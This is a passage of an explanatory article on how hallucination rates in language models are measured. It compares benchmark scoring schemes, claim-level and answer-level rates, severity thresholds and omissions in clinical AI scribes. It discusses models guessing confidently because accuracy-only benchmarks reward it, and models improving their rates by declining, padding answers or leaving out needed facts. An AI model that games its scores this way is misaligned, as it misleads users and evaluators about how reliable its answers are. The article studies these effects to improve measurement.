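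The reversal is even greater among older models. In the next table, the accuracy and published rates for four of them come from the AA-Omniscience paper, and the figures for Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.5 come from DeepLearning.AI's *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. The last two columns are calculated from the first two, with ranks in parentheses.

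| Model | Correct | Published rate | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of attempted questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% (1) | 22% (1) | 58% (6) |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% (2) | 31% (2) | 46% (3) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43% | 58% (3) | 33% (3) | 43% (1) |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% (4) | 39% (4) | 50% (4) |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% (5) | 49% (6) | 56% (5) |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 54% | 88% (6) | 40% (5) | 43% (1) |

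Claude 4.5 Haiku goes from first to last, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview goes from last to a tie for first. Rounding in the published figures could just account for the gap between GPT-5 and Haiku at the bottom, but not the gap between Haiku and Gemini. Gemini's 54% accuracy and 88% hallucination rate are also easy to misread. They add up to 142% because they are shares of different totals.

Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the better choice for someone who has to decide whether to trust an answer, even though its published rate was more than three times Haiku's. *AA-Omniscience* suggests that models like Haiku suit systems with search tools, because a model that recognizes what it doesn't know can search for it. That is plausible and a good reason to publish the rate, but the test gives models no tools, so it can't show whether they would search. Haiku would also have answered many questions wrongly without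 searching.

### Combining knowledge and restraint in one score

A model can get a low hallucination rate by knowing a lot or by declining a lot. Several tests therefore combine the two in a single score. The paper's version is the Omniscience Index, which Artificial Analysis now calls the Net Score:

Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) ÷ (c + p + i + a)

The score runs from −100 to 100. When the test came out in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, and only three of the 36 models scored above zero. The headline of the *AA-Omniscience* launch article, "all but three models are more likely to hallucinate than give a correct answer", refers to this score rather than the hallucination rate.

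A model that answers half the questions correctly and half incorrectly scores 0. A model that declines every question also scores 0, which would have placed it fourth out of 36. The paper acknowledges this weakness but considers it rare, since even the model that declined most often attempted 42% of the questions and the next attempted 65%. It suggests a future version could deduct half a point for a wrong answer instead of a full point. The model with half its answers right would then score 25, and the one that always declined would still score 0.

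SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that Wei, Karina and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2024, grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. It reports the share of all questions that a model gets right, the share of attempted questions that it gets right, and an F-score, which is the harmonic mean of the two. The harmonic mean is an average that stays close to the lower number. Subtracting the second share from 100% gives the hallucination rate over attempted questions. SimpleQA Verified, which Google researchers released in 2025 as a cleaned-up set of 1,000 of these questions, also uses the F-score as its main measure.

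For a test of N questions without partial answers, the formula simplifies to:

F = 2c ÷ (N + c + i)

The model with 700 right answers, 150 wrong ones and 150 abstentions got 70% of all questions and 82% of attempted ones right, so its F-score is 1,400 ÷ 1,850, or about 76%. Guessing instead of abstaining adds 1 to the denominator and, if the guess is correct, 2 to the numerator. A guess therefore raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. That threshold is 38% for this model but only 10% for a weak model with an F-score of 20%, so the F-score rewards guessing most in the weakest models. Under the Omniscience Index, the threshold is 50% for every model.

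The extreme case of a model that declines every question is a useful check on all these measures.

| Measure | Result for a model that always declines |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0%, the worst possible |
| Rate over all questions | 0%, the best possible |
| Rate over attempted questions | Undefined, because there are none |
| AA-Omniscience's published rate | 0%, the best possible |
| Omniscience Index or Net Score | 0, in the middle of the scale |
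| F-score | 0%, the worst possible |

MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest hallucination rate on an older version of the Artificial Analysis board, at 1%. The next lowest was 12%. By the formula, MiniCPM5-1B must have declined or partly answered nearly every question it did not get right. This may be good behavior in such a small model, but the rate alone doesn't show whether it answered any questions correctly.

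Artificial Analysis also uses the two components separately in its Intelligence Index, an overall ranking of models. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* states that accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index, and 100% minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. A model that declined every question would therefore get 5 of these 15 points. Claude Fable 5.1 gets about 8.4 by this formula, and Gemini 4 Carbon about 10.3.

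This weighting can lower the index of a model like Fable, which has high accuracy and rarely declines, when it learns more answers. Suppose it learned the answers to another 1% of the questions, all of which it had previously declined. The gain in accuracy would add 0.10 points to its index, but its hallucination rate would rise from 22 ÷ 32 to 22 ÷ 31, which would subtract about 0.11 points. Its index would fall by about 0.01 points, even though it would give more correct answers and no more wrong ones. The Net Score doesn't have this problem, since every additional correct answer raises it by the same amount.

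### The argument that tests teach models to guess

Much of the case for penalizing wrong answers comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), which attributes hallucination partly to the way researchers score models. Most benchmarks report only accuracy. If a model has a 10% chance of guessing an answer correctly, guessing earns it a tenth of a point on average and declining earns nothing, so it should always guess. Developers want good scores on these benchmarks, and training that improves the scores will also reinforce guessing.

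Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it needs to be before it answers, and setting the penalty to match. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs k points. A model that is right with probability q can expect to earn q − k(1 − q) by answering. This is positive only if:

q > k ÷ (1 + k)

The penalty k for a wrong answer should therefore be t ÷ (1 − t), so that answering is worthwhile only above a confidence threshold t. A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point, 75% requires 3 points, and 90% requires 9. Kalai and colleagues want mainstream benchmarks to adopt such penalties, because a few specialized hallucination tests would do little to offset all the benchmarks that reward guessing.

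Under the Omniscience Index, answering raises a model's expected score only if the model is more than 50% sure, and the half-point penalty that the paper suggests would lower that threshold to 33%. But AA-Omniscience follows only part of the proposal, because its prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer but not how much better. A model that declines when it is 60% sure has read the instructions reasonably, yet it scores lower on average than if it had answered.

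The ranking depends heavily on the size of the penalty. With a penalty of half a point for each wrong answer, Claude 4.5 Haiku comes last of the six older models in the table above. It comes fifth with a penalty of 1 point and first with a penalty of 3 points. With the 3-point penalty, all six models score below zero and would have done better to decline every question. This isn't quite a fair test, because nobody told the models about the penalty, and they might have declined more often otherwise. That is a good reason to state the threshold, as Kalai and colleagues recommend.

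No single penalty is right for every use, because a wrong guess does more harm in some uses than in others. A wrong drug dose could be far worse than no answer, while someone trying to remember a film's name may be glad of a guess. The *AA-Omniscience* launch article makes a similar distinction between facts, which a model should never make up, and coding, where an attempt that might not work can still be useful. A benchmark that reports results at several thresholds would serve more users than one with a fixed penalty.

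The arithmetic behind the argument is sound, but it doesn't show how much of the hallucination in current models comes from benchmark scoring. *AA-Omniscience* accepts the explanation without testing it. A proper test would train otherwise identical models under different scoring rules and compare how often they guess. Differences between existing models suggest that benchmarks are at most part of the cause. Anthropic and OpenAI faced the same public benchmarks in 2025, yet the published rate was 26% for Haiku and 81% for GPT-5. Developers can evidently train a model to decline more often, even when declining earns no credit on most tests.

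A penalty also discourages wrong guesses only if the model can tell when it is likely to be wrong. A model that is 95% confident in a false answer will give that answer under any of the thresholds above, and changing the scoring can't by itself correct that confidence.

### Separating confident errors from expressed uncertainty

Kim, Gal and colleagues, in the Oxford-led paper *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (October 2026), propose restricting the word "hallucination" to confident errors. They argue that a wrong answer is more dangerous when nothing in it warns the reader to check, so they put refusals and low-confidence answers, such as "I am not sure but maybe ...", in a separate category of expressed uncertainty. They count a response as confident if it doesn't explicitly express doubt, regardless of what goes on inside the model.

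Kim and colleagues examined 91 papers about text from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, all with "hallucination" in the title. Only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error, and only 23% treated detecting hallucinations as a different task from estimating uncertainty. Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 of the first authors. Of these, 23 said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said that their own work had done so. The survey is small, and authors with strong views on definitions may have been more likely to reply. Even so, it suggests that researchers mix the two in published rates more out of habit than disagreement.

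Kim and colleagues then divide errors further by asking the same question in different ways, which they call re-elicitation. They vary the wording, the instructions and the settings that control randomness in the model's output, without adding any hints. If the model answers the original question correctly, there is nothing to classify. Otherwise, the question gets one of three labels:

- Semantic illusion: at least one version of the question produces the correct answer.
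- Expressed uncertainty: no version produces the correct answer, but the model admits doubt in at least one.
- Confabulation: every version produces a wrong answer without any sign of doubt.

The name "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. The question does not bring out that knowledge. In a confabulation, by contrast, the model probably lacks the knowledge or cannot retrieve it. A semantic illusion may therefore need only a better prompt, while a confabulation is more likely to need new information.

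Kim and colleagues applied the labels to two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using questions from SimpleQA and TriviaQA, an older trivia set. They did this twice, first telling the models only to answer, then adding that they could say "I don't know" if uncertain. The table gives the share of unsuccessful questions under each label.

| Instructions | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
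|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| With an invitation to admit uncertainty | 4% | 64% | 32% |

Only confabulations and semantic illusions count as hallucinations. With the same models and original questions, an extra instruction allowing the models to decline therefore reduced the hallucination share of unsuccessful questions from 98% to 68%. The entire drop came from confabulations, which suggests that the models could often recognize that they lacked an answer but did not say so until the instructions allowed it. This supports Kalai and colleagues' view that many errors are guesses. But the semantic illusions remained and made up most of the errors, so allowing a model to decline evidently helps much less when it has the right answer but produces a wrong one.

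Some of the semantic illusions may be lucky guesses. A model that tries a question dozens of times has many chances to guess right, and Gemma answered the typical question in this group correctly in only 17% of rephrasings, Llama in 13%. Kim and colleagues recognize that adding rephrasings can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, so they treat the confabulation rate as an upper limit on missing knowledge. They found that the labels became fairly stable after about ten rephrasings, which makes the method practical but doesn't rule out luck.

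A more serious problem with using these labels as a hallucination rate is that they describe a question across all its versions, rather than the response a user received. Suppose a model confidently names the wrong author of a novel, then admits doubt when someone rephrases the question. If no version produces the right name, the label is "expressed uncertainty" and the error does not count as a hallucination, even though the first user got a confident falsehood. Now suppose the model declines the original question but answers a rephrased one correctly. The formal definition makes this a semantic illusion, which counts as a hallucination, although the model has not said anything false. Both results conflict with the paper's own definition of hallucination as a confident incorrect response. The labels are better suited to diagnosing errors than to counting them, and a test for users should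 grade the original response first.

This also affects the paper's findings about automatic detectors, which score how likely each response is to be a hallucination. Many detectors rely on signs of uncertainty, such as disagreement between several answers to the same question. Kim and colleagues tested seven such detectors and compared their average scores, from 0 to 1, and the share of errors they missed.

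| Instructions used for labeling | Result | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | Average score | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Answer only | Missed | 34% | 36% | 23% |
| With an invitation to admit uncertainty | Average score | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| With an invitation to admit uncertainty | Missed | 50% | 36% | 31% |

The detectors gave their highest scores to expressed uncertainty, which is not a hallucination under the paper's definition, and missed half of the confabulations that remained after the invitation. Kim and colleagues conclude that a detector can look good by flagging answers that already express uncertainty. However, the gap between 0.54 and 0.61 is much smaller than the typical spread among the seven detectors, and expressed uncertainty made up only 2% of the cases under the first set of instructions. The gap between 0.42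 and 0.57 is better evidence because the groups compared include a much larger share of uncertain cases.

A high score for expressed uncertainty is less clearly a mistake. The detectors used only the original question, but a response can get this label because the model expressed doubt only when answering another version of the question. Some of the flagged responses may therefore have been confident errors that a user would want to catch. Settling this would require separate results for original responses that contained a warning and those that did not.

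Attempts to correct errors better support the distinction between the two types of hallucination. The same seven methods corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged but only about 4% of the confabulations. Methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected about 20% of the confabulations. These figures come from two small models answering short factual questions, so they may not apply to the best current systems. Still, they give developers a good reason to try a few rephrasings before paying for a search system. Of the 91 papers that Kim and colleagues examined, about 15% concluded that a model needed outside knowledge, but most of those had not tested whether different wording would have been enough.

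## Counting claims, whole answers or only serious errors

Each question in AA-Omniscience and SimpleQA asks for a single fact, so counting answers gives about the same rate as counting claims. A biography or a page of medical advice may contain thirty claims, so a test can report the share of claims that are false, the share of answers with at least one false claim, or the share of answers with a serious error. These rates can differ by a factor of ten or more for the same set of answers.

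### Scoring a long answer claim by claim

Most claim-level tests follow the method that Min and colleagues (2023) introduced in *FActScore*. A language model splits an answer into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information. A second step checks each fact against a knowledge source, such as Wikipedia. The score for an answer y is:

f(y) = atomic facts in y that the source supports ÷ all atomic facts in y

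A model's FActScore is the average share of claims in its answers that a knowledge source supports, counting only the prompts it responds to. Subtracting the score from 100% gives a claim-level hallucination rate. Min and colleagues warn that a model may score higher by declining often or by writing less, because the score doesn't measure what an answer leaves out.

The percentage of incorrect claims also depends on whether it is averaged over answers or calculated from all the claims together. Suppose a model writes a short answer with 2 false claims out of 4 and a long one with 2 false claims out of 40. The average of the two error rates is 27.5%, but 4 false claims out of 44 is only about 9%. A reader who sees "percentage of incorrect claims" usually can't tell which calculation the developer used.

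*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, lists three assumptions behind it: that there is no dispute about whether the source supports a fact, that the pieces of information in the source don't conflict or overlap, and that every fact is equally important. Simple biographies come fairly close to meeting the first two. The third is false whenever one error would do more harm than another.

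Google DeepMind's Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), released in 2024, replaced the fixed source with web search. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), a language model splits the answer into facts, writes search queries for each one, and judges whether the results support or refute it. This lets a test cover subjects that no single reference work does, but the measured rate then depends on what the search finds. A later method, FaStFact, saves money by skipping the search when the checking model is already confident about a claim. This seems risky if the checking model has learned the same false claim as the model under test. FaStFact also uses longer passages, because search snippets often contain too little evidence.

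*Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (September 2026) describes a method for checking individual claims in systems that retrieve documents in several rounds. A model splits the answer into claims, retrying up to three times if the output is malformed. A verifying model then receives the question, a reference answer, the retrieved documents and one claim, which it labels supported, irrelevant, unverifiable or non-factual. Only supported claims count in the answer's favor.

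### How splitting and filtering change the rate

Suppose a model writes: "Marie Curie moved from Warsaw to Paris in 1891, won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1910." The only error is the last date, which should be 1911.

| How the test splits the sentence | Claims | False | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No splitting | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| One claim for each event | 3 | 1 | 33% |
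| Separate claims for each place, prize and date | 7 | 1 | 14% |

*TriQua* (2026) would probably produce something like the middle row. It records a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, attaches further details as qualifiers, and counts all of this as one claim. FActScore limits each fact to one piece of information, which is closer to the bottom row. Both methods are reasonable, but their rates are not comparable.

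Some fact-checking systems split a claim into parts, check each part, and then combine the verdicts. *CREDENCE* (2026) found that splitting improved accuracy by 25.8 percentage points on SciFact, a set of complex scientific claims, but by only 0.2 points on FEVER, whose claims are already simple. The paper describes its rule for combining verdicts as a majority vote in one passage, but in another a single refuted part refutes the whole claim. The sentence about Curie, split three ways as above, would pass under majority rule and fail under the stricter one.

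The splitting model can also make mistakes. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that the model may alter a claim, for instance by correcting a wrong date of birth, so that the answer gets credit for a claim it didn't make. This seems to be rare. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 claims from 15 responses and found one that misrepresented the response and 13 that made no sense without the surrounding text. In *VetScore* (2026), a method for scoring answers to veterinary questions, the splits had problems in 11 of 120 passages. Most were minor, with five slight changes of meaning and three claims that needed further splitting. Correcting the splits changed scores by an average of 0.07 in the affected passages and 0.006 across all 120.

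These checks suggest that the splitting is accurate, but they don't determine which split in the table above to use. All three splits represent the sentence about Curie faithfully, yet their rates range from 14% to 100%.

Filtering out claims that can't be checked affects the measured rate about as much. Long answers contain opinions, advice and vague remarks that no source can confirm or refute. Suppose an answer has 20 claims, of which the evidence supports 14, contradicts 2 and doesn't settle 4. The hallucination rate is 30% if the unsettled claims count as errors and 12.5% if they are filtered out.

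| Treatment of the 4 unsettled claims | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Keep them in the total but not as errors | 2 ÷ 20 | 10% |
| Drop them | 2 ÷ 16 | 12.5% |
| Count them as errors | 6 ÷ 20 | 30% |

VeriScore, another method that *ElementCheck* describes, extracts only verifiable claims and drops the rest. The September 2026 method gives credit only for supported claims, so it counts unverifiable ones as errors. Dropping unverifiable claims is fair to a model that offers an opinion, but too generous to one that cites an invented study, because a search that finds no trace of the study may leave the claim unsettled rather than refuted. A test of research tools should therefore count untraceable sources as errors even if it drops opinions.

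### From claims to whole answers

If a share p of claims is false and errors occur independently, the chance that an answer with n claims contains at least one error is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At a claim-level rate of 2%, an answer with 10 claims has an 18% chance of containing an error, and one with 30 claims has a 45% chance. Answers with around 30 claims are not unusual; the 15 responses in the check of 410 claims averaged about 27.

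Errors are often not independent. A model that confuses two people with the same name may get the birthplace, the employer and the date of death wrong in a single biography and make no errors in the next. Clustering leaves the claim-level rate unchanged but puts the false claims into fewer answers. In general:

answer-level rate = n × p ÷ m

where m is the average number of false claims in an answer that has any. The next table keeps the claim-level rate at 2% and changes only how the errors fall.

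| How the errors fall | Answers with 10 claims | Answers with 30 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Never more than one per answer | 20% | 60% |
| Independently | 18% | 45% |
| In groups of five | 4% | 12% |
| Every claim in an affected answer is false | 2% | 2% |

If 2% of claims are wrong and each answer contains 30 claims, anywhere from 2% to 60% of answers could contain errors. Converting a claim-level rate into an answer-level rate, or the reverse, requires knowing how long the answers are and how the errors cluster.

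Answer length affects the claim-level and answer-level rates differently. When a model writes longer answers of the same quality, its claim-level rate stays the same, but more of its answers contain an error. Padding the answers with safe background facts lowers the claim-level rate. For example, adding 10 obvious truths to an answer with 1 false claim out of 10 cuts its claim-level rate from 10% to 5%, but the answer still counts as wrong at the answer level.

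The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much answer length contributed to the legal research results that Magesh and colleagues reported. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of questions, with answers averaging 219 words, while Westlaw's tool hallucinated on 33%, with answers averaging 350 words. At Lexis+ AI's rate of error per word, 350-word answers would contain hallucinations about 26% of the time, so length could account for a little over half of the gap.

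### The units in OpenAI's system cards

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it published rates in both units. The system card's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* covers four models that could search the web. The last column here is a calculation added to the chart's figures, and it assumes independent errors and responses of equal length.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response | Responses with any error, if independent |
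|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 29% |
| GPT-5 Main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 48% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 66% |

GPT-5 Thinking's two rates are similar only because they differ in both what they count and how serious an error must be. About 4.5% of its claims were incorrect, while 4.8% of its responses contained a major error. Its responses contained about 7.5 claims on average, of which about 0.34 were incorrect, so up to 34% of responses could have contained an error of some kind. Either most of the errors were minor or they were concentrated in a few responses, but the chart doesn't show which.

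The choice of unit also changes the comparison between models. GPT-5 Thinking's error rate was 65% lower than o3's when counting incorrect claims, and 78% lower when counting responses with a major error. o3 did slightly better than GPT-4o when counting claims but slightly worse when counting responses, perhaps because o3 made more claims per response, though differences this small could also be due to chance.

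The card for GPT-5.2 again gave both rates. According to Aigazine, OpenAI used thousands of prompts that resembled real ChatGPT conversations, and an AI model with web access graded the responses.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

GPT-5 Thinking appears in both tables. In the later test, its claim-level rate is a quarter of the original, but its response-level rate is 1.5 times the original. An improvement in the model alone would not produce both changes. If its responses still had about 7.5 claims, they would have averaged only 0.08 incorrect claims each, and nearly every error would have had to be major and the only error in its response. More likely, the later test extracted more claims from each response or classified more errors as major. The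 prompts may also have changed. Comparing rates from different cards therefore does not measure progress, even when the labels match.

In the later test, GPT-5.2 made 47% fewer incorrect claims than GPT-5.1 and gave 34% fewer responses with a major error. Aigazine reports that hallucinations fell overall by "roughly 30 to 40 percent", which fits the drop in responses with a major error but not the drop in incorrect claims.

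OpenAI advertised relative reductions in false claims for GPT-5.5 Instant, a later default model in ChatGPT. Claimer's *Public evidence library* lists 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance, and a 37.3% reduction in inaccurate claims on conversations that users had flagged for errors. A model can make fewer false claims because its error rate fell or because its answers got shorter. For example, a model that goes from 2 false claims out of 20 to 1 out of 10 makes 50% fewer false claims, but its error rate is still 10%.

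OpenAI changed the unit again with GPT-6 Astra. The card's section on hallucinations has no claim-level rate. Its main measure is the share of responses to user-flagged conversations that contain any error, major or minor. Google's FACTS Grounding also fails a whole response for one unsupported claim. Both measures count against models that write more, because longer responses have more chances to contain an error. On HealthBench Professional, a test of answers for clinicians reported elsewhere in the card, longer answers instead have more chances to earn credit, so OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. The section on hallucinations mentions no adjustment for length.

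OpenAI reported 4.2% for Astra on its internal hallucination benchmark but did not state the unit. If 4.2% of claims were false, about 35% of ten-claim answers would contain an error, assuming independence. If 4.2% of ten-claim answers contained an error, only about 0.4% of claims would be false. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, whom Fortune (2026) interviewed about the launch, complained that the system card "doesn't even include the number of test items", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. With 500 independent items, the margin of error on 4.2% would be about 1.8 percentage points; with 5,000, it would be about 0.6 points. If the items are claims from the same answers, clustering would widen the margin.

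The same question arises with the error rates reported for GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model released in October 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* describes the model as "a significant step up on factuality and coding". Blake (2026), in *Enterprise AI Hallucinations Now Have Layered Controls*, reports that the factual error rate on OpenAI's own benchmarks fell from 53.6% to 16.7% at low reasoning effort, and interprets the lower figure as a failure in about one response in six.

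That reading of the unit is probably right. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the model, has only one heading under hallucinations, "Performance in Cases Flagged by Users", and a test in the Astra card has the same title. Both rates in the Astra version of the test are shares of responses. If the Terra figures come from this test, 16.7% is the share of responses with any error or, less probably, the share that repeat the error a user had flagged. If each answer made ten claims and errors were independent, a fall from 53.6% to 16.7% in the share of responses with any error would correspond to a fall from 7.4% to 1.8% in the share of claims that are wrong. Shorter answers alone are unlikely to explain the drop, because they would have to shrink from ten claims to two or three.

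Blake also calls 16.7% "the floor, not the ceiling" for the errors companies will encounter. If the figure comes from the flagged conversations, which are unusually prone to hallucination, the rate in ordinary use is probably lower than 16.7%. A company whose questions are unusually hard could still see a higher rate.

### Severity thresholds

A rate that covers only serious errors can be tiny even when errors are common. Suppose a system writes 1,000 answers with 20 claims each, 2% of the claims are false, and 1 in 50 of the false claims is serious. That makes 400 false claims, 8 of them serious. If errors are independent and no answer contains two serious ones, the same output yields four rates:

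| Measure | Rate |
|---|---|
| Answers with any error | 33% |
| Claims that are false | 2% |
| Answers with a serious error | 0.8% |
| Claims that are seriously wrong | 0.04% |

The highest rate is about 800 times the lowest. A vendor that advertises a "severe hallucination rate", as one did before a legal settlement, can therefore quote a very small number that is accurate but misleading.

This number depends heavily on who sets the threshold. An AI model did the grading in the GPT-5.2 test. In a hospital, a doctor might do it, and in a vendor's internal test, it might be an employee with an interest in the result. The right threshold also depends on the use. The wrong year for Curie's second Nobel Prize hardly matters in casual conversation, but an encyclopedia would have to correct it.

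People may disagree about which errors are serious. The studies of human judgment in earlier sections did not measure this directly, but the doctors who scored summaries of heart-attack calls agreed only slightly more than chance would predict, and FaithBench's annotators agreed less when they had to separate grey cases from clear ones. Deciding whether an error is serious is likely to involve similar grey cases.

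Small disagreements between reviewers change the serious-error rate more when serious errors are rare. In the example above, a second reviewer might agree about all 8 serious errors and also mark 8 of the other 392 as serious. The two would agree on 98% of the errors, but the second would report a serious-error rate of 1.6% of answers instead of 0.8%. A buyer who sees a serious-error rate should ask for the written definition of "serious", the number of errors behind the rate, and the results from a second reviewer who graded the errors without seeing the first reviewer's labels.

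Weighting errors avoids a sharp cut-off between serious and minor ones. *VetScore* weights claims by risk. A simple version divides the total weight of the false claims by the total weight of all claims. Suppose an answer about a dog's medicine contains ten claims. The dose has a weight of 10 and the other nine claims have a weight of 1 each. If the only error is the dose, the rate is 10 ÷ 19, or 53%, compared with 1 ÷ 19, or 5%, if the only error is the breed's country of origin. An unweighted count gives 10% in both cases. The weights are still a matter of judgment, and if the dose had a weight of 3, the same wrong dose would give a rate of 25%.

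## Deciding whether omissions count

The error rates described so far are based only on what an answer contains, so leaving the dose out of the answer about the dog's medicine would not count as an error. A model can therefore make fewer false claims and improve its rate by dropping every detail it is unsure of, even if the reader needed those details.

Suppose a hospital record contains ten facts that a patient's family doctor needs, including a penicillin allergy, and two models summarize it. The short summary makes four claims, all of them true and needed, but doesn't mention the allergy. The fuller summary makes ten claims. Nine are true and needed, including the allergy, but the tenth gives the wrong date for a follow-up appointment. Three measures apply:

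fabrication rate = false claims ÷ all claims

omission rate = required facts missing ÷ all required facts

F1 = harmonic mean of precision (the share of claims that are true) and recall (the share of required facts that are present)

| Measure | Short summary | Fuller summary |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication rate | 0 ÷ 4 = 0% | 1 ÷ 10 = 10% |
| Omission rate | 6 ÷ 10 = 60% | 1 ÷ 10 = 10% |
| F1 | 57% | 90% |

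The short summary does better on fabrications but much worse on the other two measures, even though the fuller summary's wrong date counts against it twice, once as a false claim and once because the right date is missing. F1 gives all ten facts equal weight. If the fuller summary had given a wrong drug dose instead of a wrong date, its scores would be the same, but a doctor might reasonably prefer the short one.

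### F1 at K

Calculating recall requires a list of the facts an answer should contain, and an open-ended question rarely comes with one. In 2024, the Google DeepMind team behind SAFE replaced the list with a number. The team's LongFact prompts, which ask for long factual answers, came with a measure called F1 at K, where K is the number of supported facts a reader is assumed to want. For an answer with S supported facts and N unsupported ones:

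precision = S ÷ (S + N)

recall at K = S ÷ K, up to a maximum of 1

F1 at K = 2 × precision × recall at K ÷ (precision + recall at K)

An answer with no supported facts scores 0. The choice of K can decide which of the two hospital summaries is better:

| K | Short summary | Fuller summary |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 95% |
| 5 | 89% | 95% |
| 10 | 57% | 90% |
| 64 | 12% | 24% |

When K is 4, the short summary already has enough facts, so the fuller one only loses points for its error. When K is 5 or more, the fuller summary scores higher. The DeepMind team reported results for K = 64, the median number of facts in the answers it tested, and K = 178, the maximum. Both values are based on how much the models wrote, which may differ from how much readers wanted.

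A large K also rewards guessing. While an answer has fewer than K supported facts, adding a claim raises the score on average if the claim's chance of being true is more than half the current score, as with SimpleQA's F-score. At K = 64, the fuller summary would gain from adding any claim with more than a 12% chance of being true, whereas at K = 4 the claim would need a chance of at least about 90%.

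F1 at K also doesn't measure which facts an answer contains. A summary could reach any K with true but trivial details and still leave out the allergy. The measure penalizes short answers, but finding a particular omission still requires a list of the facts the answer should include.

### Whether an omission is a hallucination

Clinical researchers mostly count omissions separately from hallucinations, but some other researchers use "hallucination" for both. Si, Yin and colleagues (2025) do so in *Two Causes, Not One*, a study of models that answer questions about images. If a model says there is no spoon in a picture of a person holding one, they call the error an omission hallucination. If it says there is a sink in a picture that contains only a toilet, they call the error a fabrication hallucination.

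The wider use of "hallucination" makes sense here because the questions are yes-or-no. "There is no spoon" is a false statement when the image shows one, so an ordinary factuality test would count it too. A caption that didn't mention the spoon would contain nothing false.

Si and colleagues give a good reason to count omissions and fabrications separately. They tested a common method for reducing hallucinations, which compares a model's output for the original image with its output for a distorted copy, and found that it reduced omissions but increased fabrications. A combined rate could have hidden this, because the fall in one could offset the rise in the other.

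Hao, Yu and You (2025), in *Beyond Facts*, apply the word to a model that ignores part of a request, which they call intent hallucination. In their example, a user asks for Spanish explorers who sailed around the world, and GPT-4o names Ferdinand Magellan, who sailed for Spain but was born in Portugal. Hao and colleagues treat the answer as factually accurate but hallucinated, because it ignores the condition that the explorers be Spanish. (The example is a little unlucky, since Magellan died before completing the voyage.)

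They also checked the facts in answers that did not meet every condition of a question. Between 14% and 98% of these answers were factually accurate, depending on the model and the type of question, so a factuality test would have passed almost all of the failures in some groups. This is a strong reason to measure missed conditions, but a separate omission rate would do so just as well without counting entirely true answers as hallucinations.

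### Omissions in clinical notes

Much of the evidence on how often models leave things out comes from medicine, where AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in 2024. Thirty-one physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts, all from their own visits. For *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (Draper, Cox and colleagues, 2025), actors performed eight consultations, and the researchers compared the notes from seven commercial scribes with a checked transcript.

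Two other studies used general language models. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo summarize doctors' notes from 100 emergency visits in San Francisco. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, mostly used GPT-4 to write notes from transcripts of mock consultations. They ran 18 experiments with different prompts and procedures, each producing 25 notes. Two doctors checked every sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. Everyone on Asgari's team worked for Tortus AI, and their first prompts came from its product.

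| Study | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues | 11.5% of notes | 18% of notes |
| Draper and colleagues | 7.8% of errors | 83.8% of errors |
| Williams and colleagues, GPT-4 only | 42% of summaries | 47% of summaries |
| Asgari and colleagues | 1.47% of sentences in the notes | 3.45% of sentences in the transcripts |

Omissions were more common than hallucinations in all four studies, but the rates have different denominators, even within the study in the last row. Asgari and colleagues found 191 hallucinated sentences among the 12,999 in the notes, and 1,712 omitted sentences among the 49,590 in the transcripts. The omission rate is therefore a little over twice the hallucination rate, although there were about nine omissions for every hallucination.

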